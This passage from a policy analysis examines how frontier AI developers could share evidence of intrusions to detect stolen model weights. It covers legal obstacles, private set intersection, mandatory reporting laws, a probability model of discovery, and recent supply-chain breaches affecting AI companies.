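Lawyers may also ask whether the law covers everything an AI developer would want to share. Daniel told Roll Call that one could make a good argument that its definitions already cover much of what AI companies need, but he would like Congress to add distillation. An address that received stolen weights is an ordinary indicator, but it might be harder to argue that the law covers a description of how an employee's account read the weights night after night.

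### Antitrust, privilege and investors

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or dividing up markets, and sharing an attacker's network address does neither. But a full account of a theft could reveal when a developer plans to launch a model or how much computing power it has, which competitors could use in their own planning. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law.

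*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers share what they know about risks, harms and safeguards with each other, but disclose information about the development of their models only to the government. The paper acknowledges that the two kinds of information overlap. The size of a stolen model, for example, is a commercial secret, but another developer could use it to work out how large a transfer to look for.

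Legal privilege gives lawyers another reason for caution. They often direct the investigation of a breach so that their communications with the investigators stay out of later lawsuits. A company may lose this protection if it shows the investigators' report to a competitor. But privilege does not normally cover the underlying facts, so the security team can write a separate note that lists only addresses, dates and file hashes.

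A company with outside investors must also avoid misleading them. If a developer warned five competitors that its weights had been stolen, while its reports to shareholders still described theft as a future possibility, the warning could become evidence in a shareholders' lawsuit. The developer's lawyers may want to delay the warning until the company has decided what to tell investors.

### Intermediaries, governments and delay

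A trusted intermediary could receive signed reports from developers, compare them in private and contact only those that had reported the same trace. It could also ask the questions an anonymous report leaves unanswered. The FMF might do this for its members if they were willing to show its staff the evidence.

However, an intermediary that collects breach reports can leak them. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two cases involving the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), a government-sponsored centre that collects reports of security problems. In January 2003 the company NGSS accused CERT of passing its findings to third parties, including potential competitors, and later cut ties with the centre. In the other case, a hacker intercepted documents from CERT about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list. Breach reports from six AI developers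 would interest a spy at least as much as those documents interested the hacker.

An intermediary can also make a sender harder to identify by pooling indicators from more organisations. If it distributed the developers' indicators with those from cloud companies, chip makers and universities, all in the same format, a recipient might have 50 possible senders to consider instead of five. The Forum's plan to share with other frontier developers would help only a little, because there are few of them.

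Sharing through the government can hide a company among many more possible sources. An address that CISA sends out might have come from an AI developer, a telephone carrier or an intelligence agency. CISA also wants to find matches between victims. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that on 9 November the agency introduced a form that asks organisations to describe attackers' methods in standard terms, so that its staff can more easily compare reports and connect incidents that look unrelated.

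This works only if the agency has enough people to read the reports and send warnings. Daniel said CISA's alerts had become less frequent, which he attributed to reduced staff and money. Developers may also worry that the public could obtain what they tell an agency, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on this.

Delaying an anonymous report can help hide who sent it when other signs of the sender's trouble are visible. If one developer resets all its employees' passwords on Monday and an anonymous report arrives on Tuesday, the others can connect the two. An intermediary could hold reports and send them once a month, but a recipient that keeps its logs for 90 days may lose up to 30 days of its oldest entries while it waits.

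The intermediary could reduce this loss by immediately asking every member to preserve its logs, without giving a reason, and sending members the traces later. It would also have to make such requests when nothing had happened, or members could infer a breach from each request.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two companies find out which items appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. Developer A could check its intruder's addresses against developer B's logs without telling B what the addresses are.

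It would not be enough for A to send B a hash of each address. There are only about 4.3 billion internet addresses of the older type, so B could calculate the hash of every one and look up A's. One common method avoids this by adding secret keys:

1. A and B agree on a way to turn each address into a number, and on a very large prime number. From then on they keep only the remainder after dividing by that prime.
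2. Each chooses a secret key, which is also a number.
3. A raises each of its numbers to the power of its key and sends B the results. B cannot work back to the addresses without A's key.
4. B raises these results to the power of its own key and returns them in the same order.
5. B also raises the numbers from its own logs to the power of its key, shuffles them and sends them to A, which raises them to the power of A's key.
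6. A compares the two lists. An address that was on both produces the same final number, because the order in which the two companies applied their keys makes no difference.

A small example shows why the last step works. If the prime is 23, A's key is 5 and B's key is 7, an address on both lists might become the number 3. A calculates 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, and B raises 13 to the seventh power, which leaves 9. For the copy of the address in B's logs, B calculates 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves 2, and A raises 2 to the fifth power, which also leaves 9. An address that becomes the number 5 would end up as 21, so A would see no match. With a prime this small, anyone could find the keys by trial and error, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

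The method hides the addresses that do not match, but a match still reveals a lot. A learns that its intruder's address is in B's logs, and it knows which company B is. B learns how many addresses A wanted to check and can guess that A has had an intruder. The six developers could hide both by running the comparison every week, whether or not they had found anything, and padding their lists to a fixed length with invented entries.

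A version for the whole group could announce only that two of the six had an address in common. Each of the four companies without a match would know that the two were among the other five, which leaves ten possible pairs. A company that learned it was one of the two would have five candidates for the other. To investigate together, the two would have to identify themselves to each other. By then they would at least have the same problem, and each would have a reason to protect the other's secret.

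Members could also misuse the method. A could add the address of a chip supplier to its list and find out whether B had been in contact with that supplier. To prevent this, an intermediary could approve each address before it entered the comparison, though A would then have to trust the intermediary with its evidence.

Private set intersection also finds only exact matches and cannot easily compare descriptions of behaviour. It would therefore make sharing safer only for evidence that matches exactly, which is the kind careful spies are least likely to leave in two places.

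### Reciprocity and compulsory reporting

All these methods make it easier for developers to speak openly, but a developer may still prefer to stay silent. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute information should receive any. This discourages free riding, but it would exclude a developer that knows of no breach, even though that developer may have an undiscovered intruder. The rule would be better for finding such breaches if searching one's own logs thoroughly and reporting the result counted as a contribution.

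A law could require companies to report. In the United States, a 2022 act directs CISA to require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. CISA's final rule was still under White House review in November 2026, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The rule would apply to most companies, other than small businesses, in 16 sectors, including information technology. A frontier developer would probably belong to that sector, and the theft of its weights would probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, but the final text could change this.

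Laws written specifically for AI may work differently. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. California has since passed SB 53, and New York has passed the RAISE Act. Whether a developer must report a theft of weights under such a law depends on how the law defines an incident. If it counted only events that had hurt somebody, a developer might not have to report a theft until someone used the stolen weights to do harm.

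There is a good case for making reporting mandatory. If every victim has to report, no developer puts itself at a disadvantage by being honest, and one agency receives evidence from all of them. Gordon and colleagues' model also supports enforcement.

Evidence from other industries also supports the FMF's worry that reporting duties will discourage voluntary sharing. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and concluded that one system can rarely both help people learn from incidents and hold companies responsible for them, because companies that expect a fine will not volunteer information. Their study concerns harm that AI systems cause, not attacks on developers, but a company whose model was stolen would face the same choice about whether to volunteer information.

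They suggest running separate systems. The US aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots and technicians. Different sources can also fill gaps in each other's accounts. In US records of aircraft striking wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources also reported.

Compulsory reporting can also fail to reveal breaches, because the 72-hour reporting period begins only when a company believes that an incident has occurred. A company that avoids looking for incidents, as lawyers reportedly advised two telephone carriers to do, never has to report.

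A better law would separate the duty to search from the duty to report. Developers would have to search their logs when an intermediary sent them traces of an intruder, and say within a few weeks whether they had found a match, found nothing or lacked the logs to tell. The deadline for reporting a theft would start only once the theft was confirmed, and this would address most of the Forum's concern.

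Congress could also protect what companies say after an incident. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a bill to create an investigations board within CISA, whose findings could not make anyone liable in court. Companies might speak more freely to such a board than to a regulator. But its members would have to vote before opening each investigation, and by the time they finished, the logs that could reveal a second victim might be gone.

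## Whether a few AI targets give enough evidence to reveal stolen weights

Even if every developer searched its logs and reported what it found, a thief might have attacked too few of them for the searches to find a match. A simple model, with probabilities chosen only for illustration, shows how much the number of victims matters.

### The chance of learning from other victims

Suppose an intruder has broken into a developer, which has not noticed, and into *k* other organisations. Each of the others detects the intruder with probability *d* and, if it does, shares a trace with probability *s*. A shared trace appears in the developer's records with probability *t*, which requires that the intruder left the same trace there and that the developer still has the logs.

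One other victim therefore exposes the breach with probability *d* × *s* × *t*, or *dst*. If the victims' chances are independent, the probability that none of them exposes it is (1 − *dst*)ᵏ. The developer learns of its breach with probability

1 − (1 − *dst*)ᵏ.

If *d* = 0.1, *s* = 1 and *t* = 0.5, each other victim has a 5% chance of exposing the breach. A member of the Frontier Model Forum has five fellow members. If the intruder attacked all five, the chance of discovery would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With ninety-nine other victims, the chance of discovery would be over 99%.

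| Assumptions | Five other victims | Ninety-nine other victims |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.1, *s* = 1, *t* = 0.5 | 23% | Over 99% |
| The same, but victims share less often (*s* = 0.3) | 7% | 78% |
| The same as the first row, but traces rarely match (*t* = 0.05) | 2.5% | 39% |
| Victims share less often and traces rarely match | 0.7% | 14% |

Competitors' reluctance to share would lower *s*, and an attacker who uses separate servers for each victim would lower *t*. Five victims are too few to make up for a lot of reluctance, whereas ninety-nine still give a 78% chance when fewer than a third of them share.

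In the model, *k* is the number of other victims, not the number of companies that have agreed to share. A thief who wants one good model may need to attack only one developer. In that case *k* is 0, and the chance is zero however much the other companies share. If the thief attacked each of the other five with a probability of one in five, the 23% in the first row would fall to about 5%.

A thief who succeeds at the first attempt has the least reason to try elsewhere, so information sharing is least likely to reveal that kind of theft. It works better if the thief first tried other developers and failed. A company that kept an intruder out can share traces of the attempt with little embarrassment, as T-Mobile showed with Salt Typhoon.

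### When every victim misses the same thing

The formula assumes that each victim has an independent chance of noticing the intruder. That is probably untrue of frontier developers, because they use similar chips, cloud platforms and security products. A method that gets past one company's monitoring may well get past the others' too.

Suppose half the time the intruder uses a method that each victim detects with probability 0.2, and half the time a method that none of them can detect. Each victim still detects the intruder 10% of the time. With *s* = 1 and *t* = 0.5, five other victims give a chance of (1 − 0.9⁵) ÷ 2, or about 20%, only slightly lower than before. But ninety-nine give just 50%, and adding more cannot raise this, because half the time no victim detects anything to share.

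The thief's habits can cause the same limit. If half of all thieves leave identical traces at every victim and the other half never leave the same trace twice, the results are again 20% and 50%.

A security tool can give every company that trusts it the same blind spot. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a free scanner that companies use to look for flaws in software. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the altered scanner gave the group a way into LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to more than 100 language models. According to Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite*, the group stole a LiteLLM maintainer's publishing credentials and released two malicious versions of the program. LiteLLM's automated systems had accepted the scanner because it was a trusted security product,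 and any other company that accepted it for that reason had the same weakness.

Victims of different kinds are less likely to share a blind spot. With the same numbers, the chance of detection is 50% for a hundred developers that share one blind spot, and 75% for fifty developers and fifty suppliers if each group's blind spot is independent. With ten victims split the same way, the chance rises only from 33% to 37%.

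### Thefts that leave nothing to match

The US research organisation RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways of stealing model weights, in nine groups. The methods range from exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords to wiretaps, bribery and armed break-ins. RAND scored how feasible each method is for attackers of different strength, but these scores do not measure how much evidence the method would leave for a second victim to match.

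A program that attackers have tampered with leaves the same altered file at every company that installs it, as SolarWinds' Orion update did. An attacker who breaks in through a software flaw may repeat the same steps elsewhere. An attacker who uses a stolen password leaves little more than a login that looks valid. An employee who copies the weights for money leaves no trace at any other company. However, the person who paid may have approached staff at several developers, which could compare those approaches.

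Some methods of theft, such as picking up the stray signals that equipment gives off, leave nothing in anyone's logs. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. A developer that found one could usefully warn other developers, but they would have to inspect their equipment as well as their logs.

The experts disagreed about how feasible many of these methods are, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. A theft by an insider usually has no other victims, so comparing evidence across victims could not reveal it.

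RAND's findings on state attackers suggest both higher and lower values of *t*. The best-resourced operations can tailor their work to a single target, which may leave no trace that appears anywhere else. But states also build reusable capabilities. Once a state has paid to develop a way in, using it against a second developer costs much less, so the state has good reason to try. The second developer can search for that method only if the first has identified it.

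Such attackers may be very unlikely to be detected. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Cases such as Operation Cloud Hopper and SolarWinds are known only because somebody noticed and disclosed them, so judging from them overstates how often such attacks are detected.

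*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a newer RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the 2024 framework to the know-how behind AI models and lists 44 ways of stealing it. A developer can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A thief who wants only the weights can therefore enter fewer places, and may leave fewer traces, than one collecting know-how.

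### Suppliers and agencies as additional sources

Sharing might reveal stolen weights even with few AI targets, because attackers often repeat themselves and many organisations besides the developers may hold evidence. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the companies accused of distillation pursued several developers. But trying another developer takes a distiller very little effort, and weight thieves may be less likely to do so because each break-in takes more effort and adds to the risk of discovery.

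A thief may also pass through a cloud host, a chip maker, a data-centre operator or a contractor on the way to a developer. One of these suppliers can improve the chance of discovery more than all the competitors together. If a cloud host detects the intruder with probability 0.5, always shares what it finds, and half of its traces match, it alone gives the developer a 25% chance of discovery, compared with 23% from the five other developers combined. A government agency can help even when there is no other victim, for example by obtaining a copy of the thief's server, but the formula leaves out such evidence.

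Better detection can also help more than additional victims. With the numbers in the table's first row, a developer has a 10% chance of noticing the intruder without help, and what it might learn from five other victims raises its total chance of discovery to 30%. Doubling the number of other victims to ten would raise the total to 46%. If there were still five but every company's detection rate doubled to 20%, the total would be 53%, because each company would notice more and have more to share.

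Several recent incidents began at AI developers' suppliers. In November 2025 an intruder exported customer data from Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website for programmers. Mixpanel noticed the intruder on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords or keys. OpenAI names no other AI developer in its statement, so the incident is not evidence that one intruder had reached several developers.

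The malicious versions of LiteLLM affected more of the industry through Mercor, a company that hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data. Clubic reports that Mercor worked for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time. According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, Mercor confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM and described itself as one of thousands of affected companies. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* notes that Mercor had not confirmed this.

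Among Mercor's customers, Meta paused all its work with the company, OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Google assessed the extent of the incident. Clubic reports that Anthropic did not comment, but The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that it was investigating too. It is not publicly known whether the four companies compared what they found.

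The Mercor breach may have exposed the developers' training methods, which are know-how rather than weights, but it still shows how a shared supplier can make up for the small number of developers. Once Mercor had confirmed the breach, all four customers knew which accounts, shared files and connections to examine, and none had to admit anything to a competitor.

Clubic reports that someone identified and removed the malicious versions of LiteLLM within 40 minutes. By August the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock had counted more than 2,500 organisations with stolen credentials. With that many victims, even a *dst* of one in a thousand gives a 92% chance of discovery. A spy who wants one company's weights can lower that chance by attacking far fewer targets.

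Organisations can look themselves up in the two firms' online tools, but a warning only helps if the victim acts on it. TechRadar reports that an independent researcher tested some of the stolen keys nearly five months after the attack and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them. TechRadar dates the attack to 24 March and Clubic to 27 March, so a company that checks its download records should include both dates.

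LiteLLM distributed another malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that the project had accidentally published in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's staff had noticed and removed the file containing the key, but had not cancelled the key. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, though one organisation may account for many of them. Five days after the release, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

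Other users could still check for this version without any victim's help, because LiteLLM had published the version number. Wiz also saw that, about four and a half hours after the release, the thieves were trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to find out which AI models each account could use. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's expense. A spy with the same credentials might look for stored weights instead.

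A developer that had installed the malicious version should therefore search its cloud logs for every use of the exposed keys from an unfamiliar address, even if the program ran only briefly on an unimportant machine. A spy who obtained a key from the criminals would leave none of their malware or server addresses behind, so the key might be the only link between the two incidents.

### Evidence that the weights left

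Finding an intruder does not show that the intruder took anything. In May 2026, another poisoned code library, TanStack, affected two OpenAI employees' devices. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it saw activity, including credential theft, in some of its code repositories that matched public descriptions of the malware. Those descriptions probably helped OpenAI recognise what had happened, and another developer's account of an attack might help in the same way.

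OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the company found no evidence that anyone had compromised its production systems or intellectual property. The Hacker News dropped the qualification and reported that nobody had. Even a company with no records can truthfully report that it found no evidence of theft, so the claim means little unless the company also describes what it was able to check.

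A developer may need only one suspicious login or connection to detect an intruder, but it needs records from every place that holds the weights to find out whether they were stolen.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| A current list of all copies of the weights, including backups and partial copies | Where a thief could have found them |
| Every read of a weight file, with the account, machine, time and amount of data | Whether somebody read enough to make a copy |
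| Model launches, training runs, tests and backups | Which reads had a legitimate purpose |
| Data leaving each machine, including transfers to other customers of the same cloud platform | Whether a copy went out, and where it went |
| Uses of the decryption keys, if the stored weights are encrypted | Whether the thief could run what they copied |
| Visits to the data centre and removals of disks | Whether somebody could have carried a copy out |

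The list of copies needs particular care, because RAND counts additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the attack routes. A developer may have complete logs for its main storage but none for a test machine where an engineer left a copy. The developer should also keep its logs on a separate system that an intruder with access to the weights cannot alter.

Suppose a model takes up one terabyte, and the storage logs for May show that programs read 43 terabytes of weights. The developer's other records show 40 launches and two backups, which account for 42 terabytes. The remaining terabyte may come from an engineer who loaded the model and then cancelled the launch. But if the account that read it also sent a terabyte to an unknown storage bucket the next night, the developer has strong evidence of theft.

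A smaller transfer could still be theft. A thief can store each weight less precisely, which might shrink the copy to half or a quarter of its original size with some loss of quality. So the developer should look for transfers well below one terabyte, and add up small transfers over several weeks.

Access controls can make a finding that weights were not stolen more convincing. According to RAND, most uses of a model do not require unrestricted access to its full weights, so a developer can let programs run the model through an interface that resists copying. If an intruder controlled only accounts that used this interface, and the developer can show that the interface worked properly, the developer has good reason to believe that the weights were not stolen. But if hundreds of ordinary accounts could read the files directly, almost any intrusion leaves it unclear whether the weights were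 stolen.

Thieves sometimes reveal a theft by publishing the weights. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked, including a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023. A developer can compare published files with its own, but a spy would keep the copy private.

The need for these records reduces the chance of proving a theft. Suppose the developer has the 23% chance of learning about the intruder from others, and its records would then show a theft 30% of the time. Its chance of proving the theft this way would be about 7%. If the developer improved its records so that they would show a theft 90% of the time, which it could do without help from its competitors, the chance would be about 20%.
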